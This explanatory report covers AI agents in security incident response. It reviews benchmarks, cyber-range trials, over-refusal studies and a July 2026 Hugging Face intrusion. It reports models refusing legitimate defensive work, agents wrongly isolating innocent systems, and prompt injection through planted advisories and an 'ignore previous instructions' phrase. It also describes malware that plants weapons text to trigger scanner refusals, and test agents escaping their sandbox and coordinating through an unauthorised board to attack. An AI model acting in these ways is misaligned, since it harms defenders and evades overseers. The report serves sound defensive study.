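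The timings come from an example in *frontier security agents lack restraint* (2026), a post by Barnes. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 first acts at step 4, while the attacker is still using the stolen password. Claude Sonnet 4.5 first acts at step 11, after the attacker has reached the data. It isn't clear how much acting early helps in the test itself. The paper describes an attacker who advances until contained, but according to the caption for this example, the attack runs to completion whatever the defender does.

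Suppose that at step 5 the freight company's agent also blocks the billing provider's website, on the theory that criminals go after payments. The attack is still over, but the company can't send invoices until somebody works out why. GPT-5.2 often made this kind of mistake, blocking harmless billing and human-resources sites.

Waiting to act doesn't reliably prevent such mistakes. In one episode that Barnes published, Claude Sonnet 4.5 investigated through step 11 and isolated the right machine at step 12, but then blocked a harmless domain at step 13.

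### Why the success rate looks so good

The paper covers four models, each tested on 40 incidents:

| Model | Right targets contained | Incidents with wrongful containment | Incidents where planted text got into the agent's commands | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 97% | 38% | 3.46 |
| Gemini 3 | 100% | 97% | 50% | 3.35 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 100% | 90% | 78% | 2.99 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85% | 72% | 40% | 2.76 |

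Three of these models almost always cut off the right targets, but they also cut off something innocent in at least nine incidents out of ten. Barnes calls this a calibration failure, meaning that the models' readiness to act doesn't match the strength of their evidence.

The problem doesn't show up in the overall score either. The score adds a point for each right containment and subtracts half a point for each wrong one, up to a cap, but has no penalty for letting the attacker continue. The freight company's agent would gain 1 point for resetting the clerk's account and lose 0.5 for blocking the billing provider, so it would still score higher than an agent that did neither. A small model that Barnes trained on these scores still made wrongful containments in 70% of incidents.

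Barnes's post has later results for eight models and more measures. One is the share of containment actions taken after the agent had fetched trusted evidence about the target. Isolating a server without first looking at any log that mentions it fails this check, even if it was the right server.

| Model | Incidents where it acted | Incidents with wrongful containment | Wrong actions per right one | Actions after checking evidence | First containment (average step) |
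|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 92.5% | 0.39 | 72.2% | 9.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 97.5% | 0.79 | 62.6% | 7.8 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 92.5% | 65.0% | 0.42 | 54.2% | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75.0% | 57.5% | 0.44 | 42.9% | 8.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45.0% | 0.44 | 39.2% | 10.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 0.45 | 37.5% | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 97.5% | 60.0% | 0.21 | 35.2% | 4.3 |
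| Kimi K2.5 | 52.5% | 45.0% | 0.69 | 26.7% | 10.6 |

Barnes singles out Claude Sonnet 4.5 for its restraint, but much of its low rate comes from taking no containment action. In 15 of the 40 incidents, it investigated and wrote its report without containing anything, and the attacker reached the final stage every time. It acted in the other 25 and cut off something innocent in 18 of them (72%). The same calculation gives 86% for Kimi K2.5 and 62% for GPT-5.2 Codex, a version of GPT-5.2 for programming. GPT-5.2 Codex was the most accurate when it acted, although it acted early and seldom checked first.

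That is a problem for the evidence check, which Barnes uses to rank the models on his leaderboard. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranks first even though it committed wrongful containment in 37 of 40 incidents, probably because healthy machines appear in logs too. An agent can fetch an ordinary log entry about the payroll server, misread it and isolate the server, and the action will still count as checked. Barnes is right that an agent that guesses correctly without looking will eventually guess wrong. But a security team should also consider whether the evidence supported the action, which this check doesn't measure.

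Some of the wrongful containments are also debatable. GPT-5.2 regularly isolated the machine the attacker moves to after stealing the password, which the answer key counts as a mistake. Many responders would isolate that machine if they thought the attacker had reached it. Blocking the human-resources site is much harder to defend, but the published rates combine both kinds of containment.

The four models that appear in both tables had lower rates of wrongful containment in the second. DeepSeek's rate fell from 90% to 65%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 72% to 45%. Given changes this large, a ten-point gap between two models is weak evidence of a real difference.

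The settings may also have made the models look worse than they are. According to the leaderboard's page, *The OpenSec Incident Response Calibration Index* (2026), Barnes limited each response to 600 tokens and didn't turn on extended reasoning, so Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted without it. All the models now have successors, and nobody has given the same incidents to human analysts, who might also block the billing provider when tired.

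### Instructions planted in the evidence

OpenSec also tests prompt injection, which SIR-Bench leaves out. In the freight company's case, the attacker might leave an email that looks like a warning from a security company and names the payroll provider's domain as a criminal server. If the agent believes it and blocks the domain, the attacker has disrupted the payroll without breaking into anything. (Planted text can also aim to make a model refuse to continue, which researchers have tried in a live competition.)

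Every OpenSec incident contains text planted in material that the agent must read to do its job. The crudest kind, which tells the model to ignore its previous instructions, succeeded in at most 7.5% of incidents. Fake advisories and forged log entries succeeded far more often, in 45% of incidents against Claude Opus 4.6, 42.5% against Claude Sonnet 4.6, 25% against GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5, 20% against Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 15% against the other three models. More elaborate texts, which work in several steps or switch languages, succeeded in at most 15%.

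These rates may be too high because Barnes counts the planted text as successful if the agent runs any command containing something that appeared only in that text, such as a domain name. Read literally, this includes searching the logs for the domain, which a careful analyst would do to check whether the warning was genuine. The two models that most often checked evidence before acting also have the highest rates, as one would expect if some of the counted cases were searches. Counting only containment actions would show whether the rates are inflated.

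### Language models defending live networks

In a cyber range, a bad containment decision has real effects on the machines. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) had language models defend several ranges against an AI attacker. On a network of 30 machines, the attacker captured 20 of 30 targets when nobody defended. When Claude Opus 4.6 had control of all the machines, the attacker captured none, and the defence cost $1.31.

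The agent achieved this with firewall rules that left every server unreachable. The test counted only captured targets, so it scored the defence as 100% successful. A freight company using the same rules would keep its contracts but lose bookings because customers couldn't reach its servers.

The same researchers ran two longer and more realistic exercises, in which the defender started 30 minutes before the attacker and had a map of the network and the administrators' passwords. In the first, which modelled a hospital operator and a government agency, Claude Opus 4.6 removed malware from an earlier break-in, noticed the attacker after 32 minutes and had blocked the attacker's address by minute 48. The attacker took over no machines, but mainly because of strong passwords already in place. A smaller model also lost no machines there, even though it put its firewall rules on its own computer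 and watched the wrong part of the network. The researchers also stopped the Claude Opus 4.6 trial after 7 hours, when the attacker was making no progress, whereas the undefended network had taken about 48 hours to fall.

The second exercise went worse. Claude Opus 4.6 changed every user's password on a simulated company's network but left the factory passwords on the monitoring system. The attacker logged in there, found the commands the defender had used to change the passwords, and read a new administrator password from them. The defence still slowed the attacker from about 4 hours to 12 and reduced the machines lost from 11 to 6. The smaller model saved none of the 11. Four hours in, it turned off password logins on its own machine without first setting up another way to log in, and locked itself out. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran each of these combinations only once, so another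 run could easily end differently.

One way to limit the damage is to prevent the model from acting directly. *PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) describes a system in which the model searches the logs and fills in a form, and ordinary software carries out the request only if the form is complete and the action is on an approved list. The researchers ran 18 attacks on a small network, using three models, and the only approved action was blocking a network connection. The system stopped 13 of the attacks, between 26 and 76 seconds after the model received its first instructions. In those cases the attacker infected one machine and stole nothing. In the other five, the attacker infected seven machines and stole four files. Four of the five failures happened because the model never submitted a valid form. GPT-5.2, the newest of the three models, had no failures.

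This is fast enough to matter, and at least one of the blocks was precise. The company's monitoring data and the attacker's traffic were going to the same address through different ports (numbered channels), and GPT-5.2 blocked only the attacker's port. But every trial contained an attack, so the results don't show how often the agents would block something when there is no attack. Barbieri and colleagues also didn't test planted instructions. The approved list would stop a deceived model from wiping a server, but it would let the model block the payroll provider, because blocking is approved. The researchers also want the software to check that the target appears in the logs, but a domain the attacker had planted there would pass that check.

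### The September 2026 trial of learned defenders

In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) penalised agents for wrongful containment. The agents are small programs rather than language models. They were trained by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions in a simulator and gradually favours those that lead to better scores. They can't read an email or explain a decision, so the results don't show how well Claude or GPT would do, but the trial's design would work for any kind of defender.

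The network had 37 virtual machines and ran on a cyber range belonging to the Swedish Defence Research Agency. Simulated employees exchanged emails and opened files while an automated tool attacked for two hours. Every 30 seconds, the defender received any new alerts and could shut down a machine, cut it off from other parts of the network, or wait.

Each machine has one penalty for every 30 seconds that the attacker controls it and another for every 30 seconds that the defender keeps it switched off. For the payroll server, these are 7 and 5. Shutting it down in advance is therefore worthwhile only if the attacker would otherwise have at least a 71% chance of taking it, ignoring any spread to other machines. Isolating the server has a penalty of 2.5, which lowers the threshold to 36%, but machines in the same part of the network can still reach it.

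The researchers compared two trained agents with a fixed rule that responds to every alert, with doing nothing, and with five people experienced in reading logs. One version of the attacker explored the network widely, and the other headed straight for the payroll server. The table gives average costs with the simulated employees at work.

| Defender | Exploring attacker: total cost | Part caused by the defender | Direct attacker: total cost | Part caused by the defender |
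|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody acts | 10,875 | 0 | 2,883 | 0 |
| Fixed rule | 12,157 | 10,107 | 9,525 | 8,046 |
| Agent trained without false alarms | 14,270 | 12,456 | 13,205 | 11,770 |
| Agent trained with false alarms | 8,597 | 5,565 | 5,812 | 4,157 |
| People | 2,875 | 1,069 | 2,956 | 815 |

Against the direct attacker, every automated defender did more harm than the attack would have done alone, and even the human defenders did no better than if they had done nothing. Against the exploring attacker, the agent trained with false alarms reduced the total harm by about a fifth, though its results varied widely between runs. The human defenders reduced it by about three quarters.

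The people weren't much better at stopping the attacker. Against the exploring version, the attack itself cost 1,806 with people defending and 1,815 with the more aggressive trained agent. But that agent's own shutdowns and isolations cost almost 12 times as much as the people's. The people may have judged the alerts better partly because they could read the full logs, while the agents got a simplified summary. Only five people took part, with one scored session each, but the difference is too big to attribute to one talented analyst.

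A language model can also read the full logs, so it might come closer to the human result. Running a current model on this network, with the same two commands and the same penalties, would test its judgement better than counting captured targets. The trial of Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 machines would have looked very different if the model had lost points for each unreachable server.

### Commands that failed and users who undid them

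Nyberg and colleagues also list the problems they ran into, several of which would affect a language model just as much. The defender's commands sometimes never ran, for instance because the command queue was full. The software assumed that they had worked, so an agent could treat a machine as safely off while the attacker was still using it. Checking is hard because a machine that has been shut down can't confirm that it is off.

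The first version of the isolation command also cut the machine off from the monitoring system, so the defender could no longer see what happened on it. The researchers had also planned a command for deleting user accounts, but dropped it because the attacker mostly took over the main administrator account, and deleting that account breaks the machine.

In several runs, the attack tool malfunctioned and did very little. The researchers credited the defenders for the low attack activity until they noticed that an agent that did nothing was scoring very well. After that, they ran an undefended attack at the start of each day to check that the tool worked. They also found that the machine where the attacker started had no monitoring software, so no defender could see or remove the attacker there.

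Trials like these still leave out most of the people involved in a real response. No manager has to approve a shutdown, and no customer complains about one. At first the simulated employees could switch machines on, as real employees can, but they kept restarting ones the defender had just shut down, so the researchers removed that ability. In a real incident, the freight company would have to phone the night shift and ask them to leave the machines off.

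## Refusals during a live defence competition

In the tests so far, refusals were mostly a complication, as when Claude Opus 4.7 refused to work on one of SecRespond's ten servers. In March 2026, researchers at Scale AI, which supplies training data and tests to AI developers, published *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), a study focused on refusals. It used requests from students whose systems were under attack by professional hackers.

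Many safety tests contain only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would get full marks. Some newer tests add harmless requests and penalise models for refusing them. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index of this kind in December, but limited it to harms that have no legitimate use. Defenders' requests are harder to classify because attackers ask for much the same help.

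### What the students asked

At the US National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, student teams keep live systems running while professionals try to break in. The study covers 2,390 conversations with three models from 2024. Each conversation is one request and one answer. In the table below, "system hardening" means closing off ways into a system, for example by changing unsafe settings.

| Requests | Refused |
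|---|---|
| All | 12.2% |
| To Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
| To GPT-4o | 10.2% |
| To Llama 3.3 70B | 6.6% |
| About system hardening | 43.8% |
| About malware analysis | 34.3% |
| About vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| About incident response | 18.9% |
| About log analysis | 0% |

There were 291 refusals in 2,390 conversations overall, which suggests that each request went to only one of the models. If so, part of the threefold gap between Claude and Llama may exist because the students asked them different things.

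A program produced these rates by searching each answer for phrases such as "I'm unable to". To check it, three of the researchers read 200 answers and decided by majority which were refusals. The program found refusals in 50% of the answers, and the people found them in 35%. Program and people agreed on 80% of the answers, which is enough to work out the full breakdown:

| | People: refusal | People: no refusal |
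|---|---|---|
| Program: refusal | 65 | 35 |
| Program: no refusal | 5 | 95 |

More than a third of the answers that the program flagged were therefore not refusals. Campbell and colleagues conclude that their published rates are upper bounds, but this doesn't follow. The program flagged half of the sample but only 12.2% of all answers, so flagged answers, and hence false alarms, are heavily overrepresented in the sample. If 35% of the 291 flagged answers are false alarms and 5% of the other 2,099 are missed refusals, the two errors almost cancel out and the true rate is 12.3%. The 5% comes from only five answers, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 18%.

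The errors are a bigger problem for the comparison between tasks. The program also counts an answer as a refusal if it contains a phrase like "potentially malicious". A model could fully explain the scheduled task on the freight company's server, correctly call it potentially malicious, and have its answer counted as a refusal. Such phrases are more natural in an answer about malware than in one about firewall rules, so false positives probably inflate some of the highest refusal rates.

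The program would also miss a vague answer that contains no apology or warning. In Scale's own summary, *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, Campbell (2026) describes the 12.2% as outright refusals and says that unhelpful answers would push the figure higher. According to the paper, however, the 12.2% already includes both outright refusals and unhelpful answers.

The requests were also sorted by task using keywords, and each went into the first category it matched. Log analysis came last on the list, so a student's request for help finding malware in a log would count as malware analysis. This leaves log analysis with the requests a model is least likely to refuse. A question about installing antivirus software would also count as malware analysis, because "virus" was one of that category's keywords. Some categories may also be small, since seven refusals out of 16 requests would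 be enough to give 43.8%.

The broad pattern is still believable, because Kassianik and colleagues found the same contrast in newer models. The strictest of these refused nearly all attack exercises but few log investigations.

### Attack words and claims of permission

The researchers listed 11 words that suggest an attack, such as "exploit", "payload" and "bypass". The models refused 30.5% of the requests that contained one of these words and 11.2% of the rest. These rates imply that about 118 requests contained a listed word and that the models refused 36 of them. The other 255 refusals (88%) were for requests that contained none of the words. Even if the words caused the whole difference in refusal rates, replacing them would have prevented only about 23 refusals.

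It isn't clear that attack words such as "exploit" caused the difference in refusals. The paper describes the two groups of requests as equivalent in meaning, but they are different requests, and those that mention exploits probably ask for riskier things on average. Rewording the same requests without the attack words would test this. The researchers say they did so, but report results only for a similar test of claims of permission.

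The meaning of a whole request predicted refusals better than single words did. Campbell and colleagues turned each request into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and trained a classifier to predict refusals from it. Given a random pair of one refused and one answered request, the classifier rated the refused one as more likely to be refused about 83% of the time. The figure was 57% for a classifier using only whether a request contained attack words or a claim of permission, and guessing would give 50%. Refused requests also tended to be near each other. On average, the models had refused 33% of the ten closest neighbours of a refused request, compared with 12% for an answered one.

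The researchers infer that models react to how close a request is to harmful material, regardless of who is asking. This would explain why most refusals involved none of the listed words. But the same clusters would appear if the refusals were justified, because requests for attack tools resemble each other. The program's false alarms would form clusters too, around malware.

Oddly, the models refused students more often when they said they had permission. They refused 21.8% of requests that contained a phrase such as "blue team" (the defending side in an exercise) or "authorized", compared with 11.6% of the others. They refused 50.0% of requests that combined such a phrase with an attack word, though that figure seems to be based on about ten requests. Campbell and colleagues suggest that a justification marks the request as sensitive, or that models have learned to associate such claims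 with attackers, who also make them.

A simpler explanation is that people justify themselves when their request sounds bad. In the paper's example, a student wants a tool that tries default passwords on every web application in a network, to train people for a competition try-out. A defender could use the tool to find weak passwords, but the student gives a different purpose, and an attacker would want the same code. Llama refused, and it is debatable whether that was a mistake. The list of phrases that counted as claims of permission is also too broad. It includes "competition" and "defender", so a question about Microsoft Defender, the Windows antivirus program, may have counted as one.

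The researchers tried to separate the effect of claiming permission from that of the task itself by rewriting requests to remove the claims. The refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Between 100 and 150 requests probably contained such a claim, so the drop amounts to around ten refusals. In the example, Llama answered the reworded request in full, even though the request still mentioned a cybersecurity challenge.

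This is better evidence than the raw comparison, but it has one serious weakness. The paper describes the reworded requests as ones that had been refused. If the researchers retried only those requests, the refusal rate could fall but not rise. Some of the fall would have happened without rewording, because models don't always give the same answer to the same request. Resending the original requests would have shown how much.

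Campbell adds that models were somewhat more willing to help when a student described damage already under way. This would be good news for responders, but he gives no figures.

The study can't show whether refusals hurt the students. The methods section describes a comparison between each team's refusal rate and its competition score, but the paper reports no result. Every conversation also stops after one answer, so it's unclear whether students reworded refused questions and got help soon after. Campbell and colleagues expect refusals to be worse for autonomous agents, which they say can't rephrase or retry. But whether an agent can retry depends on its harness, which could resend a request or pass it to another model.

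### Refusals from 2026 models

Nobody appears to have repeated the competition study with current models. The closest large test, *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026), gave ten models 430 pieces of vulnerable software and set three tasks for each: find and explain a flaw, demonstrate that someone could trigger it, and turn it into a working attack. Three security experts judged how much each demonstration would help an attacker and rated 157 as lower-risk, for example because they only make a program crash.

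Five of the seven hosted models refused every demonstration and every attack. They differed greatly on explanations, which are the closest of the three to what a responder needs when working out how an attacker took over a server. Some figures below are calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Explanations refused | Lower-risk demonstrations refused | Higher-risk demonstrations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
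| Claude Opus 5.5 | 49% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1% | 100% | 100% |
| GLM 5.3 (open-weight) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The two other hosted models answered some demonstrations but were poor at distinguishing higher-risk ones from lower-risk ones. Claude Opus 4.8 refused lower-risk demonstrations more often (93%) than higher-risk ones (76%). The three open-weight models rarely refused. They completed 62 to 68% of the safe tasks whose results the researchers could check, but also 59 to 64% of the risky ones, so attackers benefit from them too.

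Filters run by the provider, or automatic switches to another model, accounted for 99.5% of the hosted models' refusals; the models themselves made almost none. Nearly all of Claude Opus 5.5's refusals were switches to the older Claude Opus 5. Saebo and colleagues stopped the task at that point, so they don't know how often the older model would have finished the job. A real user might have got a usable answer, though probably a weaker one.

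The older model may also refuse. *Permission Denied* (2026), a test of coding agents in locked-down environments, recorded 39 trial-ending refusals by Claude Opus 5 and only two by Claude Opus 4.8. In another case in the paper, Claude Opus 4.8 was already handling Claude Fable 5's requests as a substitute, and it refused the same material.

The timing of refusals can matter as much as their frequency. GPT-6 Astra refused before doing any work in 863 of its 865 refusals, so a responder loses a few seconds. GPT-5.6 Terra had used an average of 367,000 tokens by the time a refusal ended the task. A responder could wait a long time for that agent and then have to start again, although in a few cases it had already left a working result.

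Saebo and colleagues also tested claims of permission more carefully than the competition study did. They ran the same 50 pieces of software through five models with no introduction and with each of four introductions, such as a statement that the user works on the software's security team. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 39 of 73 safe requests without an introduction and between 27 and 37 with one. GPT-5.6 Terra refused fewer of the risky requests when given an introduction. The other three models barely changed. Each version ran only once, so small differences may be due to chance. Still, a responder can't count on an explanation to help, and with some models it may lead to more refusals.

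Log analysis had no refusals in the competition study, but safeguards can block it in other settings. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, had agents search about 80,000 log records and judge whether the data was real or artificial. Safeguards blocked 21 of 31 attempts by Anthropic's Claude Fable, including all eight at the highest reasoning setting. Even with retries, 10 of the 20 planned reviews produced no result. The account had verified access, which should have reduced the refusals.

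Kassianik and colleagues counted only 5 refusals in 93 log investigations by Claude Fable 5, and a repeated attempt could still earn the points. Talos's agents opened raw log files with command-line tools and played roles such as threat hunter, while the other agents searched through Splunk. Neither group tested which difference affected the number of refusals. Reasoning effort may partly explain the gap, because an agent that works for longer gives a filter more text to check. Talos had no refusals from Claude Sonnet 5 at low or medium effort, one at high effort, and four and five at the two highest settings.

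Bianco (2026) argues in *The safety penalty*, a Talos blog post, that providers tighten safeguards as their models get better at cyber tasks. Kassianik and colleagues' attack exercises offer some support for this. The two smaller GPT-5.6 models refused 10 and 39 of 117 attempts, while the largest refused 106. But GPT-6 Astra refused far fewer requests to explain software flaws than the older GPT-5.6 Sol, so a newer model isn't necessarily stricter about defensive work. Bianco recommends that security teams record how often models refuse their tasks and keep a substitute ready. Refusal rates vary so much between models and tests that a team would learn more from its own records than from any published average.

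### A fake weapons request in malware

If a filter can stop an analysis, attackers have a reason to set it off. In August 2026, the security company ESET described a script that a Russia-aligned group, UAC-0099, had used in the early stages of an attack on a target in Ukraine. The script downloads and installs a program that the group uses to bring in more malware. It also contains a fake request for help building a nuclear weapon, written as a comment, which the computer skips when it runs the script. ESET believes the group wanted the request to make an AI scanner stop before it reached the malicious code.

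There is no public evidence that this worked. Neither ESET nor Markovic (2026), in *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware*, reports any scanner that stopped at the comment. Markovic notes that Ukraine's computer emergency team had already documented the group's chain of malware in July.

Schneier (2026), in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*, had already described a similar case in June, in which spyware began with fake instructions and text about nuclear and biological weapons. According to the account he quotes, this could confuse a poorly built system that feeds the start of a file straight to a model, but conventional malware detection would still work. Other attackers have tried to persuade the model instead of triggering a refusal. For example, ESET mentions a planted instruction to report a malicious package as clean.

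In a small experiment with Claude Opus 4.6, *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) found that planted text of this kind had no effect. In all seven tests, some of which used weapons terms, the model recognised the text as irrelevant or as an attempt to manipulate it. However, it refused to work on readable code that functioned like real malware in all eight repeated runs, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 refused such code in all three of its runs. This is a problem for defenders because the malware they need to examine already contains such code. When the code was disguised, Claude Opus 4.6 analysed it without refusing. The experiment covers only these two older models, and a provider's separate filter might react to a weapons request that the model would ignore.

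The harm from a successful trick depends on how the scanner handles a file that its model won't read. If the scanner treats the file as clean, the malware gets through. ESET advises companies to run further checks whenever a model gives no answer. With those checks in place, the fake request would draw attention to the script.

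## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 attackers broke into its systems, and its security team used language models to find out what the attackers had done. Some of those models refused to help. This is the best-documented real case of defenders using AI, because Hugging Face and the company responsible for the attack have both published long accounts of it.

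The attackers were AI models. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws and had switched off the filters that normally block such work. The models escaped their test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, which they guessed was storing the test's answers. The campaign ran from 9 to 13 July, and the models were inside Hugging Face's systems for about the last two and a half days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes agents coordinating through an unauthorised shared message board. Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) report in *Deviant Machines* that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 took part in the attack, with no human directing it. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing workers, obtained credentials and downloaded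 four private code repositories.

### The alert that nobody received

Hugging Face uses language models to sort the records from its monitoring software and separate real signals from daily noise. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, this system exposed the compromise by connecting several signals. A single signal often looks harmless. At the freight company, a foreign login, a new administrator account and a large upload could each have an innocent explanation, but all three in one night would be hard to explain away.

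On 27 July Hugging Face followed up with a full timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Hatagale's detailed summary, *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, adds that the system connected the signals but didn't raise the alert's priority or page the on-call team. A second summary, noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, gives a different reason, that the signals were not connected while the attack was running. Hatagale's version fits the company's disclosure better. It also fits one of Hugging Face's later repairs, which was to ensure that a serious alert pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

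The agents broke in on Saturday 11 July. On Thursday 16 July, Hugging Face wrote that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", so responders probably noticed it on Monday 13 July, the day they cut the attackers off. Hatagale says the missed page delayed the response, but not by how much. More than a quarter of the recorded actions came on the Sunday and Monday, when the agents used stolen credentials on the internal network, got into the company's source code and copied data out. A phone call on Saturday night might have prevented much of this.

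OpenAI missed a chance too. On 27 June one of its monitoring tools flagged agents in an earlier run of the same kind of test. Responders traced the activity to the test, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. At both companies, software detected something and the organisation failed to act on it. SIR-Bench and similar benchmarks score an agent's verdict on an alert, so they would not reveal this kind of failure.

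### What Claude Opus and Fable refused

To reconstruct the attack, the responders first sent hosted models large volumes of real attack commands, exploit code and traces of the channel through which the attackers controlled the machines. Hugging Face says the providers' safeguards blocked these requests because they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) describes the blocked tasks as malware analysis and incident-response analysis.

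The company didn't name the models at first. According to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, the company's later timeline identified them as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Claude Fable. The disclosure had said that using hosted models "did not work", but the timeline said only that they "refused a large part of that work". The models presumably completed the rest, but it isn't clear what that was. Forlini's article includes no comment from Anthropic.

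Hugging Face met more refusals than some of the tests would suggest. Claude Opus and Fable refused very little of Kassianik and colleagues' log investigation, and the students' log-analysis requests in the defence competition met no refusals. Hugging Face also called its work log analysis, but its logs were the attackers' own and full of working commands and hidden code. Reading them was close to reverse-engineering malware, which means working out how it functions. noze reports Hugging Face's complaint that the safeguards treated reverse-engineering an exploit the same as launching one. A security team can therefore learn little from a low refusal rate for "log analysis" unless the test logs resemble the ones it will have to read.

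The disclosure and both summaries of the timeline omit several details that would help other teams: the number of refused requests, the exact versions of the two models, the results of any attempts to reword the requests, and whether Hugging Face had verified access from Anthropic. Hugging Face apparently didn't have OpenAI's equivalent at the time, since OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that it had added Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme as part of its response to the incident.

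The responders then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released about a month earlier. They ran it on Hugging Face's own machines, using a version from Nvidia that stores the model's parameters less precisely to save memory. Running the model there also kept the credentials in the logs inside the company, which would have been an advantage even if Claude had answered everything.

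### From scrambled logs to a list of damage

The agents had worked from a machine outside Hugging Face, on which a customer of the cloud company Modal was running an unprotected application. skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, which reproduces long extracts from the company's report, explains that the responders retrieved some of the agents' logs from this machine while stopping the intrusion. They matched these logs of what the agents tried with records from Hugging Face's systems, which help show which attempts worked.

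**Decoding** came first, because the agents had disguised much of what they sent. They cut data into pieces, scrambled it with a key and compressed it. The scrambling method, called XOR, combines the number that stands for each character with a number from the key. For example, the letter K is 75, and combining it with a key value of 42 gives 97, the number for a lowercase a. Combining 97 with 42 gives 75 again, so anyone who has the key can reverse the process. Without decoding, a search of the scrambled data for text that looks like a password or an access token will find nothing.

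Hugging Face's first automated scan ran into this problem. GLM-5.2 worked out the scheme and recovered the key, which the agents had leaked in their own logs. According to Hatagale, decoding the data produced roughly four times as many findings as the first scan, mostly access tokens. noze restates this as the first scan finding only 25% of the secrets. That percentage counts only the secrets the company eventually found, and there may be more, since Hugging Face deciphered most but not all of the hidden data.

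This is the clearest evidence that the model helped, because we can compare the results with and without it. But the result without the model came from a simple scan. XOR is common in malware, so an experienced analyst might also have recognised it, though perhaps not as quickly.

Grouping reduced about 17,600 actions to about 6,280 clusters, just under three actions each on average. Most of the actions failed, and the agents kept returning to earlier leads, so many clusters probably contain repeated attempts at the same thing. Reading every cluster would still take a person over 100 hours at one minute each. The important actions are also easy to miss. Hatagale reports that only 56 actions, about 0.3% of the total, copied data out, so a summary could cover 99% of the log and omit all of them.

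**The timeline** orders the actions and links them to events on the company's systems. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, an animated replay, divides 17,613 actions into nine phases. The table uses noze's daily figures.

| Date | Recorded actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 July | 3,779 | Leaving the test environment and setting up communications |
| Friday 10 July | 1,135 | Looking for ways in |
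| Saturday 11 July | 7,677 | Breaking into Hugging Face and gaining administrator rights |
| Sunday 12 July | 3,892 | Exploring the internal network and source code with stolen credentials |
| Monday 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data, trying to keep access and removing traces |

OpenAI later investigated the same events, and its account agrees with Hugging Face's on the main points. Both companies date the break-in to 11 July and say the agents took about 13 hours to get from one compromised worker to control of several internal systems. This agreement is reassuring, but OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's timeline, so the two accounts aren't fully independent.

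Stolen credentials needed a separate list, because any that still worked could let an attacker back in. This happened on OpenAI's own network on 19 July, when agents in another test found a signing key that earlier agents had left where anyone could read it and used it to regain administrator access to an internal server.

The next day, an exchange with OpenAI provided a partial check on Hugging Face's work. OpenAI's responders had found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company, and they asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, describes this as the moment when OpenAI realised that its own models were behind the break-in. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the same storage account and the name of OpenAI's server.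 These were real traces of the attacker, though nothing published shows whether GLM-5.2 found them. Hugging Face had also begun replacing credentials as a precaution, so it may have replaced the two credentials without knowing that they were stolen.

**Telling real damage from decoys** is the step that Hugging Face explains least. It says that its analysis agents did this, but not how. One difficulty is that a command in the attackers' log may have had no effect. For instance, all the destructive commands that the attacking agents sent to Hugging Face's cloud services included an option that simulates an action without carrying it out. Anyone who overlooked this option might wrongly report that the attacking agents had deleted a server.

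Hugging Face can settle many such questions from its own records, without a language model. Its network records ruled out bulk copying of one internal database, and its published software still matched the expected digital fingerprints. From this, the company concluded that the only customer content the agents had reached was five datasets of answers to security tests. OpenAI's report mentions ten protected rows from a model-evaluation dataset but doesn't identify the dataset, so it isn't clear whether it was one of the five.

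Files on the affected machines were harder to judge. SANS, a security training company, wrote a post-mortem with the Cloud Security Alliance, and Hugging Face's responders reviewed it. According to a co-author's account published by SANS, the agents had scattered code from the test across the systems, and responders couldn't distinguish it from real rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence. They rebuilt roughly a third of the company's infrastructure from clean copies. This was sensible, but it suggests that they couldn't use the AI analysis to determine which machines were safe. Some of the "decoys" may also have been leftovers from the test that were not meant to deceive, since Hugging Face used the word before it knew who the attacker was.

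### What came before containment

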